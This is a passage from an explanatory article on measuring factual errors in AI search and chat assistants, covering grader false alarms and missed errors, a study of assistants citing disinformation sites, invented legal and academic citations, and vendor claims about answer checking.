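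Checking one answer doesn't establish that a later answer to the same question is correct. When researchers repeated a question about five hours later, Reddit Answers used exactly the same sources in 42% of comparisons for questions from large communities and 25% for questions from small ones. When the sources differed, it almost never produced the same text.

### Developers' own measurements

Developers also run audits, and they have access to more realistic questions than outsiders do. For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI used a grader with web search to measure errors on production-like prompts. This is closer to everyday use than a benchmark of deliberately hard questions, but the formula for F still applies.

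False alarms can make an improvement look much smaller than it is. Suppose a grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If 5% of a model's claims are false, the grader reports an error rate of 8.8%. If only 2% of a new model's claims are false, the grader reports 6.5%. The reported rate falls by only about a quarter, although the true rate falls by 60%.

Missed errors, unlike false alarms, make the reported error rate too low. Fan and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of about 1% for GPT-5's error rate on LongFact. Any false alarms would be included in that 1%, so there can be few of them, but missed errors would not be included. A grader that caught only a third of false claims, as SAFE did on FaStFact-Bench, would report 1% for a text in which 3% of the claims were false.

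Comparing models is even harder when a developer changes its grader between them, because a stricter grader can make a better model look worse. The cleanest comparison would run the old and new models through the same grader and have people label a sample of both what it flagged and what it passed.

### When the answer matches a bad source

The audits of AI Overviews and Reddit Answers test whether an answer agrees with its sources, but the sources can be wrong. About 92% of the comments Reddit Answers selected were direct replies to the original post, compared with 53% of all comments. People usually correct a comment by replying to it, so Reddit Answers may be more likely to pick up a mistake than its correction. Goyal and colleagues did not test this.

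In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured both the quality of the sources and how well they supported the assistants' answers. They chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had already investigated, on subjects such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. With search always on, they asked four chat assistants about each claim in six ways, three written as if by someone checking the claim and three as if by someone who believed it.

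| Assistant | Statements supported by cited pages | Statements supported by non-credible pages | Conversations citing disinformation sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 1.2% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 1.4% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.0% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 74.1% | 1.0% | 4% |

The assistants rarely relied on bad sources, although GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one disinformation site in about one in seven conversations. When Qwen Chat cited a non-credible source, about 60% of the factual statements in that answer were based on such sources. A few of its answers therefore relied mostly on unreliable pages, even though its average was low.

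The assistants cited bad sources most often on the war in Ukraine. Across the four assistants, Vykopal and colleagues counted about 130 citations of disinformation sources on that topic and traced roughly three-quarters to Russian propaganda outlets. A checker that accepts any supporting page would pass a false statement taken from one of these sites. If other sites have copied the story, a second search may only find more pages that repeat it.

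The third column of the table is based on ratings of whole websites, so it isn't an error rate. The ratings can't reveal a mistake in one article on a generally reliable site, or a correct fact on an unreliable one. Vykopal and colleagues did not measure how many of the statements were false.

Not every statement outside the first column is an error. A single language model judged each statement against the five most similar 500-character excerpts, so it could miss support elsewhere on a page, and nobody checked its judgments by hand.

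The topics probably made good sources easier to find. GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited a fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations because fact-checkers had already written about these claims, which they couldn't have done for a new error.

How a user asks seems to matter a little. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8% when the user wanted to check a claim and 2.7% when the user believed it, though the margins of error overlap. GPT-5's share of credible sources was 85.8% when it reasoned at length and 69.8% when it did not. But it switched to long reasoning automatically, and in only 58 of 600 conversations, so the difference may come from the questions.

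### Errors that nobody checked

The best-known failures of language models in professional work are poor evidence of how well searching catches errors, because apparently nobody searched. Magesh and colleagues recount one case in which a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Looking up the citations in a legal database would have shown that the decisions did not exist.

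Hallucinations have also appeared in academic writing, according to Qiu and colleagues, who give a 2026 study by Sakai and colleagues as their example. When a published paper cites an invented reference, its authors, reviewers and editors have all missed the error, but perhaps none of them looked the reference up. A search for the title would usually expose the error, as with other reference failures.

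HalluHard's comparison with human annotators showed that automatic checkers are good at checking references, so a journal could use them to screen reference lists before publication and send only the doubtful entries to an editor. This screening would catch invented papers, but not real papers that an author describes wrongly.

The vendors of the legal tools, by contrast, claim to check their answers. LexisNexis says every prompt to Lexis+ AI goes through at least five "crucial checkpoints", and Thomson Reuters cites "checks and balances" in Westlaw's tool. The answer that relied on *Casey* passed whatever checks LexisNexis ran. Because the company publishes few technical details, outsiders can't tell whether those checks included a search for later decisions.

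Google likewise states that overviews appear where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Yet Xu and colleagues found nearly 4,000 claims that a cited page contradicted or on which the cited pages disagreed. Google had already found all of those pages, so it could have caught these errors without further search by comparing the overviews more closely with their sources. The same comparison would not have caught the error in the *Casey* answer, because *Reynolds* describes the overruled standard just as the answer did.
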